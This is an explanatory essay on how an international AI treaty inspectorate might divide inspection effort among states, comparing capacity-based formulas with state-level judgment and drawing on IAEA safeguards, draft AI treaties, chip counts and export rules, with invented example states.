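# How to divide AI treaty inspections among states: by computing capacity or by judging each state

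## The decision an AI inspectorate would face

An AI treaty would be an agreement among states to limit or report some part of their work on artificial intelligence, for instance by capping the size of the training runs that produce the most capable models. States that distrust one another would want someone to check compliance. One common suggestion is an international inspectorate loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. No such AI inspectorate is known to exist. If states created one, it would have limited staff and would have to decide how much of their time to spend on each state.

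Aldora and Brevia are two invented states. Each has AI chips with the combined computing power of 400,000 Nvidia H100s (a data-center chip commonly used as a yardstick), housed in six data centers. Aldora files its declarations on time, admits inspectors the morning they ask, and lets the inspectorate read its data centers' power meters from abroad. Brevia filed its last declaration eleven weeks late, its guards have twice kept inspectors at the gate for two days, and its government refuses remote readings. Inspectors have never caught either state in a violation. The inspectorate must decide whether the two should receive the same inspections next year.

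There is a decent case for inspecting the two countries equally. What a state could do in secret depends heavily on its chips, and 400,000 H100-equivalents would train the same forbidden model in either country. Punctuality is easy, and a government that meant to cheat would have good reason to be punctual. Equal treatment may also be easier for states to accept, since Brevia's government is unlikely to ratify a treaty under which foreign officials judge its conduct.

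But equal inspections would leave the inspectorate less sure about Brevia than about Aldora. Inspectors arrive in Aldora with a year of meter readings, while in Brevia they start with a late declaration. A two-day wait at the gate might also give an operator in Brevia time to stop a training run and tidy up the logs. Equal inspections could also discourage openness, which exposes commercial and military secrets. If Aldora gets nothing in return for it, its government may stop being so open.

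Extra inspection helps only where the state lets inspectors in. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The statement blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation for the agency's inability to verify the country's highly enriched uranium. A longer inspection schedule would not, by itself, have given inspectors access.

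### The two rules and the ground between them

Installed compute (*C*) is the computing power of the AI chips physically present in a state, measured in one common unit. Verification effort (*E*) is all the work spent checking that state.

The **capacity rule** sets the verification effort for each state, *E*, from its capacity, *C*, alone. The formula, *E* = *f*(*C*), is the same for every state, so two states with equal capacity get equal effort, and the inspectorate doesn't have to judge either one. Effort need not rise in proportion to capacity. Negotiators could decide that a state with twice as many chips gets only 50% more inspection.

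Under **state-level judgment**, officials decide how much inspection effort each state gets by weighing its computing capacity together with other facts about it. Two such facts are its compliance record, meaning the documented history of how it has met its duties under the agreement, and its transparency, meaning what it lets inspectors see now. A state with a spotless record can become less transparent, for example by restricting inspectors' access after an election. Different officials might weigh the same facts and reach a different figure.

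These are the ends of a range, and a workable scheme would probably sit somewhere inside it. A formula can include the record. Suppose *E* = *f*(*C*) × *m*, where *m* comes from a published table: 0.8 for a state with five years of punctual declarations, 1.3 for a state that delayed inspectors in the past year. Suppose also that *f*(*C*) comes to 100 person-days of inspection, a person-day being one inspector with access to a facility during one day, for up to eight hours. Aldora, if its record is long enough, then gets 80 person-days and Brevia 130, and nobody exercises any discretion once the table is agreed. (A day at Brevia's locked gate would not count as a person-day, though the inspectorate would still pay for it.)

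A formula can also limit judgment. The treaty might let officials choose any figure within 25 percent of *f*(*C*), which is between 75 and 125 person-days for both states. Officials could still inspect Aldora less than Brevia, but they could not give Aldora fewer than 75 person-days, however favorably they judged it. All these numbers are made up, and the negotiators of a real treaty would have to justify their own.

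The examples differ in which facts count and in how much freedom officials have in weighing them. A government that fears biased officials could accept the published table but reject the 25 percent band, while one that considers its past private would reject both.

The IAEA has experience with much of this range. Its older rules tied inspection closely to facilities and nuclear material, which led to complaints that it was concentrating effort on trusted states such as Japan and Germany. It then moved to the State-level concept, under which it plans safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole and may take six kinds of fact about the state into account. The European Union supports the concept for its efficiency and effectiveness, though in June 2026 it was still looking forward to more information on how the approach was developing.

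### Verification effort, and why there is never enough

Inspection effort varies in frequency (how often inspectors visit) and intensity (how much they do on each visit). Inspectors may make a short visit to count a few racks of chips, or spend a week reconstructing what a data center has computed over several months. The rest of the work happens at headquarters, where analysts compare declarations with images, sensor data and trade records, so a state that receives few visits may still take up a lot of analysts' time.

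The IAEA's figures illustrate the mix. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025. It also checked over 24,000 seals, took almost 1,000 samples, operated close to 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. That is fewer than sixteen field verifications per state on average, but the number varies widely because many states have hardly any nuclear material. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency performed just over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per location. The amount of material and the number of facilities it monitored kept rising, and Massimo Aparo, the head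 of its safeguards department, expected that "our workload will only keep growing."

An AI inspectorate would probably run short of staff sooner, because it would need people who understand both data-center hardware and the training of large models, and AI companies would be bidding for the same people. Host governments also limit access. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the United States and the Soviet Union were divided in early 1963 over a comprehensive nuclear test ban only by the yearly quota of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. Even a well-funded AI inspectorate could run short of permitted visits.

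Because the inspectorate has a fixed staff, it can inspect one state more only by inspecting others less. If it spends thirty extra person-days in Brevia, it must take them from Aldora or from a third country that has done nothing to warrant more or less attention.

### Why chips, and what an inspector would do with them

Verification proposals usually focus on chips and data centers because these are much easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train the most capable AI models. The chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Operators gather them in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, and some of this shows up in utility records and satellite images. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files that someone can copy, and a researcher can carry a better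 training method in their head.

However, locating a chip reveals little about how it is used. The same machines can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model at night. A treaty's aims therefore have to become claims that someone can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and reports that the mechanisms vary in maturity. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are fairly confident that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, in ways that can be verified and independently audited.

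An inspector visiting one of Brevia's data centers under such a treaty might start by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the declaration. The inspector would then check the seals and cameras left on the previous visit and compare the power records with the declared workload. A hall that Brevia reported as idle, for example, should not have drawn full power for six weeks. The inspector would also examine the cabling, because large training runs usually need many chips joined by fast connections. The most demanding check would be to rerun a stored portion of a declared training run on equipment that both sides trust and compare the results. This requires the operator's cooperation and a good deal of technical preparation.

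None of this would find a data center that Brevia never declared. To find one, the inspectorate would depend on analysts at headquarters, who could compare chip sales with declared stocks and search satellite images for unexplained construction. It would also have to decide how to divide its effort between inspecting declared sites and looking for hidden ones, as the IAEA had to.

### The IAEA's agreements and conclusions

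The IAEA defines safeguards as technical measures that let it independently verify that a state is keeping its legal commitment not to divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. An Additional Protocol gives the agency more information and access to more locations. The European Union says the agency needs this protocol to give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

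Where a state has both instruments in force, the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion, its yearly finding that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) explains that this requires no indication that the state has diverted declared material, misused a facility or kept anything undeclared. The agency can then apply integrated safeguards, a combination of measures that usually involves fewer routine inspections. This is the closest existing parallel to a discount for Aldora.

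For 2025, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reports that 138 states had both instruments in force and that 75 of them received the broader conclusion. According to the European Union, the IAEA was still evaluating the other 63. The number of states receiving the conclusion has hardly changed in recent years. It was 74 for 2022 (Hiroshima for Peace), 74 for 2023 (Nuclear Engineering International) and 75 for 2024. Japan has received the conclusion every year since 2003.

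The 2024 counts show how differently the agency stands toward different states.

| Agreement in force, 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
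| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | No conclusion |
| Agreements on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreements (China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

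*Counts from Nuclear Engineering International.*

A state may not be at fault when the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion about it. In 2025 the IAEA was again unable to draw that conclusion for Ukraine, and the European Union attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control that kept inspectors from certain material. An AI treaty that used a similar conclusion as a mark of good conduct would have to allow for such cases.

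The five voluntary agreements matter most for AI. They cover only selected facilities and let the state withdraw material. The United States and China, the two leading countries in frontier AI, both have agreements of this kind. So the IAEA's long experience of dividing inspections comes mostly from states that renounced nuclear weapons, and much less from the powers that kept them. An AI inspectorate that copied this arrangement in full would inspect middling states most closely and the leading states only by invitation, which would defeat the purpose of most proposed AI treaties.

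### Where AI treaty verification stands in late 2026

Governments are talking about AI risk but have said little in public about inspection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council at its September 23, 2026 meeting on AI and international security. Five days later, the Lowy Institute commentary *AI needs trust* warned that AI arms control will fail without some way to check commitments. That same week, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel lets one government warn another but gives neither the right to enter a data center.

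Even for the channel, public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported on November 17 in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

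Researchers have gone further than governments. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work and surveys methods the two could use to check each other. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western authors, conclude that practical and mutually acceptable arrangements will require more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to urge specialists to do the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely. Deciding how to divide inspections among states is part of that work. If a treaty did come, it might be negotiated in a hurry after an accident, and negotiators would then use whatever rule was already available.

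### The steps of the allocation

An inspectorate would have to take its decisions in a certain order, because each one needs the result of the one before.

1. Choose the measure of AI capacity. A formula is useless until states agree on what to count and in what unit.
2. Turn each state's capacity into a baseline number of inspection days. At this point Aldora and Brevia still receive the same.
3. Decide which facts about a state may move it off that baseline. The IAEA's years of letting inspection follow nuclear material are the best evidence on whether any should.
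4. Set how far a good record may reduce inspection, including a floor below which no state can fall.
5. Guard the judgment against bias, by settling who weighs the facts and how a state can contest the result.
6. Correct for records that mislead or go out of date, since a government can behave well for years in order to earn lighter inspection, or can simply change.
7. Fit the totals to the staff available. The sum of what all states ought to receive will almost certainly exceed it.

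Under a pure capacity rule, the inspectorate would calculate the staffing total directly from the baseline, and Aldora and Brevia would get identical schedules.

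## Choosing the measure of a state's AI capacity

A capacity rule, *E* = *f*(*C*), requires a number for *C*. Negotiators could use a count of AI chips, the electricity that data centers draw, the size of a state's largest cluster of chips, the computing it spends on training, or the capability of its best model. Aldora and Brevia have equal chip counts but may differ on the other measures, so one of them could receive more inspectors because of the measure chosen, before anyone considers its conduct.

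Inspectors must be able to check the measure without relying on the state's word, and it has to track what the treaty restricts. It should also remain valid for several years, because chips and algorithms improve much faster than governments renegotiate treaties.

### Counting chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty to halt progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft measures capacity in chips, counted as H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its "total processing performance" (TPP), 15,824. US export rules also use TPP. A chip that does twice as many operations per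 second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP, so a state can't change its total by picking a convenient number format.

Inspectors could check much of this count against the racks and sales records. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to register the chips in all but its smallest clusters, giving their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction.

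The count misses undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the gap between those figures is more than twice Brevia's entire stock. The count also leaves out memory, which matters for training, though Scher and colleagues consider it less important than speed.

Faster chips are easy to account for because they count as more H100-equivalents, but better algorithms are harder. The MIRI draft relies on a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. If inspectors monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents this year, they would have to monitor clusters above about five next year and about two the year after to cover the same capability. Within three years the threshold would fall below a single H100, and sooner if progress has sped up since the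 estimate.

An algorithmic advance that all states share doesn't change their ranking, because everyone's chips become more useful by the same factor, but an advance that one state keeps secret can. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed for the same results by a factor of about seven. If Brevia's researchers found something similar and kept it secret, their 400,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of nearly 3 million in Aldora, and inspectors counting racks would not notice.

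### Clusters and electricity

A total count can be the same for one huge data center and a thousand small ones. The difference matters for a cap on training, since a large training run needs many chips working together. For each cluster size, the table shows how long the cluster would take to reach two of the limits in the MIRI draft, and which of four detection methods would work well for foreign inspectors.

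| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Methods that would work well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Satellites, power monitoring, sales records, site inspections |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Satellites, power monitoring, sales records, site inspections |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Sales records, site inspections |
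| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Sales records, site inspections |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Sales records |

*Estimates from Scher and colleagues, who assume that operators use the chips at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers.*

Suppose Aldora keeps 300,000 of its 400,000 H100-equivalents in one data center, while Brevia spreads the same total evenly over six. If the treaty banned runs above 10²⁴ operations, the difference would hardly matter, because any of Brevia's sites could pass that limit in under five hours. If the limit were 10²⁷, Aldora's largest site would need about 39 days on the same assumptions, and each of Brevia's about 176. Only Aldora's site could then complete a secret run between two quarterly inspections.

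The problem with this measure is that someone has to decide where a cluster ends. In the MIRI draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on the same job, or are linked by connections totaling more than 25 gigabits per second. Under that definition, fast lines between Brevia's six sites could make them a single cluster of 400,000 chips. A looser definition would encourage Brevia to split its training runs across sites, and it would become outdated as researchers got better at splitting them. For that reason, the draft would restrict research on such methods.

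Cluster size also matters less if a treaty restricts the use of finished models, because an operator can run copies of a model on scattered machines. Scher and colleagues judged that using the models of August 2025 would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become much more capable since, which strengthens the case for counting all of a state's chips.

Electricity use is easier to observe from outside. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so Brevia's 400,000 would need 280 megawatts before cooling, and transmission lines that carry that much power show up on satellite images. But aluminum smelters and desalination plants have similar lines. The MIRI draft's appendix suggests inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a data center. The appendix doesn't rely on power monitoring for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer.

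Power use is also a poor measure of computing capacity. If Aldora moved to newer chips that needed half the electricity for the same work, it would draw 140 megawatts against Brevia's 280 and would receive less inspection for equal capacity. Each new generation of chips would change the comparison again. Power readings are more useful as a check on the chip count. If a site's declared chips should draw 40 megawatts and the meter shows 90, inspectors know to visit that site next.

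### Training compute and model capability

The computing that a state spends on training is the measure closest to what a cap on training restricts. Inspectors could add up the declared runs and rerun portions of them to check the figures. But a government that hid a run would lower its own score and, under a capacity rule, the number of inspections it received. Even an accurate total can mislead, because Brevia might use nearly all its chips to serve customers this year, score close to zero, and switch to training in January. Two states with equal totals could also have models of very different ability, since some developers use better algorithms than others.

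Governments ultimately worry about what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but they use computing as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft allows inspectors to test a model after training so that the results can inform changes to the thresholds.

Capability is a poor measure for ranking states, though. Anyone can download an openly released model, so dozens of countries might tie for having the best one, and a government with a secret model would not submit it for testing. New prompting methods can also raise an old model's scores, so a state's rank could change without any change in the state itself, and test results could be out of date within months.

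A count in H100-equivalents is probably the best basis for the formula, because inspectors can check it and it doesn't fall when a state does less AI work for a year. Cluster size could then help determine what inspectors do at each site.

### What the draft treaties tie inspection to

The MIRI draft sets limits on training runs, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and on the size of clusters outside monitored facilities.

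| Threshold | Applies to | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Training a new model | Banned |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Banned |
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Needs advance reporting and approval, and may be monitored |
| 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster of chips | Must be in a declared facility under continuous verification |

The ban would start at a level of training compute below that of some models that existed when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at 16 partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, and partly because few individuals own that many, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

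A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds as the MIRI version but different institutions. A new agency would carry out inspections under a fifteen-member council that decides mostly by majority. In the MIRI version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can block a decision. The MIRI version also counts memory when it defines a cluster, to stop developers from spreading illicit training over many small sets of chips.

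Neither text has a formula for dividing inspectors among states, but verification effort would roughly follow the number and size of a state's clusters, because every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would be under continuous on-site verification. In the MIRI version, inspectors would also start with the largest clusters. They would begin with those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and take up to two years over the rest. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites on credible information, are capped at twenty per state per year, whatever the state's capacity.

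A state's record could change the intensity of its routine monitoring only if the council found that it had violated the treaty, in which case the council could require additional monitoring there. In the MIRI version, the United States or China could veto such a decision about itself. Neither text would reduce monitoring for good conduct. Inspectors could treat data centers differently, but only according to how likely each site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A military site might have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if states thought it unfair.

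The provision closest to judging a state as a whole applies to trade, and there is no similar one for inspections. Before approving a transfer of chip-making equipment, officials would assess the risk that the receiving state would divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

Under these texts, a declaration eleven weeks late would still put Brevia in breach of its duty to update the register every 90 days. A two-day wait at the gate would also breach the 24-hour limit for access if the visit were a challenge inspection. Because the deadlines are so exact, much of what looks like merely a poor record is a violation the council can act on. Aldora would still gain nothing from its openness.

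The MIRI team cites two earlier works for ways to locate and monitor chips: Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) and Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification.

### What older treaties suggest

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Two short studies from the event are relevant to how an inspectorate might allocate its effort. Both were done quickly, so their numbers are best treated as rough guides.

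Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time. Those inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

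From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate with three layers. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would make routine visits to "top-tier facilities." Finally, some computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a suspected violator backed by a great power.

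If "top-tier" means largest, routine visits would follow capacity and the remaining visits would follow events. The outline doesn't use a state's past conduct. An anomaly concerns what one facility is doing now, so the triggers are less open to political bias than a judgment about a whole government. But they could work against open states. Aldora shares its meter readings, so the network would have more data and could find many odd patterns that turn out to be innocent. Brevia refuses remote readings and would set off fewer alarms. The inspectorate could fix this by treating missing data as an anomaly, but transparency would then affect verification effort.

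They also give reasons to expect any AI measure to become outdated quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection protocols still largely work, they argue, because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Keeping the measure current would take expert staff, but international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

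The second study, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, looked at whether states build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. It gave 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100, using six weighted variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each had a weight of 2.0. Automatic triggers for inspection and coverage of the different phases of a weapon's life each had a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on states' own satellites and sensors had lower weights.

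Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. The highest scores were for START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), all nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues attribute these scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks.

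That explanation fits the three treaties well, but it fits the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which had the fourth-highest score (48.82), less well. Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions, which suggests that strong verification can also come from one side having much more leverage than the other. An AI treaty among many states might have neither condition. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting and triggers than on deep access to systems and training data.

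A weighted score like this can show which treaties have more verification on paper. Users can also change the weights in the online tool to see how much the ranking depends on them. But the score compares treaties, so an inspectorate can't use it to decide how to treat two states under the same treaty. The score also doesn't measure whether inspectors detected violations.

Negotiators who couldn't agree on a measure of AI capacity might try a similar composite. Suppose it combined the size of a state's largest cluster with its electricity use, and the higher state scored 100 on each. Aldora, with its big site and efficient chips, would score 100 for its cluster and 50 for electricity, while Brevia would score 22 and 100. With equal weights, Aldora leads by 75 to 61. If electricity counts three times as much as the cluster, Brevia leads by 81 to 63. The two states have the same computing power,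 so the choice of weights alone would decide which received more inspection.

### Compute located abroad

Even a simple chip count requires deciding which state each chip counts toward, because a data center may be located in one state, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer from a third.

US export policy has had to deal with such cases. In 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country. Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) described questions about whether AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained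 advanced Nvidia chips this way without the required licenses. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a license if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this applied even when the buyer was outside China.

A new rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or other states under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, about 758 H100-equivalents. A company counts as being from one of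 these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

The same rule also tests for location and ownership. It adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States. It also combines the capacity of data centers that operators have linked to work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. States that adopt an AI treaty with a similar threshold could expect companies to respond in the same way.

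The US threshold would be far too high for the MIRI draft because, on that draft's assumptions, 758 H100-equivalents could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in just over 15 days.

The choice of test can change how states rank. A third invented state, Corvia, has 200,000 H100-equivalents of its own. A company from Aldora builds a data center there with another 250,000 and rents all of it to a company from Brevia.

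| How the treaty counts the rented site | Aldora | Brevia | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 400,000 | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| By the owner's headquarters | 650,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| By the customer's headquarters | 400,000 | 650,000 | 200,000 |
| Toward all three | 650,000 | 650,000 | 450,000 |

Each of the first three methods ranks a different state first. Counting the site toward all three states avoids the dispute, but it produces a total of 1.75 million H100-equivalents when only 1.25 million exist. With a fixed staff, the extra inspection days for Aldora and Brevia would come from states that host no foreign data centers and rent none.

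Counting by customer assigns the capacity to Brevia, whose company would end up with any forbidden model. This suits export controls, where officials care about who benefits and can put the burden on the seller, better than it suits inspections. Inspectors given extra person-days in Brevia would visit Brevia's own data centers, while the machines in question were running in Corvia. Customers can also change from one week to the next, and they can rent through intermediaries. Ownership is more stable, but counting by owner requires tracing parent companies, and the parent's government may have no right to let inspectors into a building abroad.

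Location is the most practical basis for the baseline. Inspectors have to go where the chips are, Corvia's government controls their access, and they can check the number by counting the chips. The MIRI draft likewise makes each state responsible for declaring the clusters within its jurisdiction. Corvia would receive more inspection because of work that foreigners do there, and its government may object. But it could refuse the data center or charge the owner for the cost of hosting inspectors.

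The inspectorate would still need to know the owner and the customer, so a treaty could oblige operators to report both for any large rental. Inspectors in Corvia would then know whose training runs they are checking. Although computing capacity can be counted for only one state, several states can have legal duties over the same training run. Under the MIRI draft, each state must stop banned training by any entity within its jurisdiction, and the commentary considers a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. All three governments could be in breach over the same run. If the company's conduct should also affect how much inspection Brevia receives at home, it should do so as part of Brevia's record, not its capacity.

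Counting by location fails if Corvia never joins the treaty. The rented site would then disappear from the count, and inspectors would have no right to enter it. To prevent this, the MIRI draft includes a presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the agreement, but that would not affect chips already there. If the rented site already has its chips, the treaty could count it toward Aldora, whose company owns it, and make Aldora's government responsible for getting the company to share its records.

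## Turning capacity into inspection days

Once states agree to count chips, they still have to decide how many inspection days a given number of chips should bring. If a state doubles its stock, its inspection days could double, grow by half or stay the same. Treaties on nuclear material, chemicals and missiles have handled this in different ways, and probability theory helps explain which approach suits AI.

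### The ceilings in the IAEA's agreements

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, limits routine inspection by formula. Under paragraph 78, the agency must keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Paragraphs 79 and 80 set a ceiling for each facility, based on its type and the amount of nuclear material it holds or handles in a year, whichever amount is greater.

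The unit is the "effective kilogram", which counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of 4% enriched reactor fuel is 1.6 effective kilograms. In the table, *K* is the number of effective kilograms at the facility.

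| Facility | Most routine inspection allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with *K* of 5 or less | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √*K* person-days, or 450 if that is higher |
| All other facilities | 100 + 0.4 × *K* person-days |

*From INFCIRC/153, with its "man-years" converted at 300 person-days each.*

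Suppose a state has ten reactors, a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of 4% enriched fuel a year, and a plant that handles 900 kilograms of plutonium. The reactors allow 500 person-days of inspection a year. The fuel plant has 1,600 effective kilograms, which allows 100 + 640 = 740 person-days. The plutonium plant allows 30 × √900 = 900. The total is 2,140 person-days, or about seven inspectors working all year.

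If both plants quadrupled in size, the ceiling for the fuel plant would rise nearly in proportion, from 740 to 2,660 person-days. The ceiling for the plutonium plant would only double, to 1,800, because it rises with the square root of the plant's size. Below 225 kilograms of plutonium, the ceiling stays at the minimum of 450 person-days.

These are ceilings, and the agency usually needs less. For certain types of facility, it often needs much less, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Under paragraph 81 of the model agreement, the actual amount of inspection should depend on factors including the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, the state's nuclear links with other countries, technical progress in safeguards, and how promptly the state sends its reports. Brevia's late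 declaration would therefore have counted even under this agreement.

INFCIRC/153 applies the square root to each facility separately. If an AI treaty did the same, two states with equal computing power could face different amounts of inspection. Suppose again that Aldora has 300,000 H100-equivalents in one data center and 20,000 in each of five others, while Brevia has the same total split equally among six sites. The square roots add up to about 1,255 for Aldora and 1,549 for Brevia, so Brevia would face 23% more inspection. Negotiators might want that, since six large sites take more travel than one, but unless they choose it deliberately, the formula should use each state's total.

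### The Safeguards Criteria

The ceilings limited how much inspection could be done but did not define how much was enough. The agency wrote the Safeguards Criteria to do that, developing them between 1988 and 1995, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. They prescribe a set of checks for each type of facility, and the frequency and intensity of each, based on the quantity and type of nuclear material.

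The starting point is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

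The agency then asked how long a state would need to turn stolen material into metal parts for a bomb, and set a timeliness goal for each kind of material.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
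| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

*Conversion times from the glossary, timeliness goals from the 2014 document.*

The goals are a compromise with what is practical. By the agency's own estimate, a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the metal parts before inspectors returned.

Intensity depends on a target detection probability, which is the chance that the planned checks would reveal a violation of a stated size. The Criteria set this target at 20%, 50% or 90%, with the higher levels for material that can be used directly in weapons. The target also depends on what the inspection is for, such as a yearly stocktaking or a check on a shipment.

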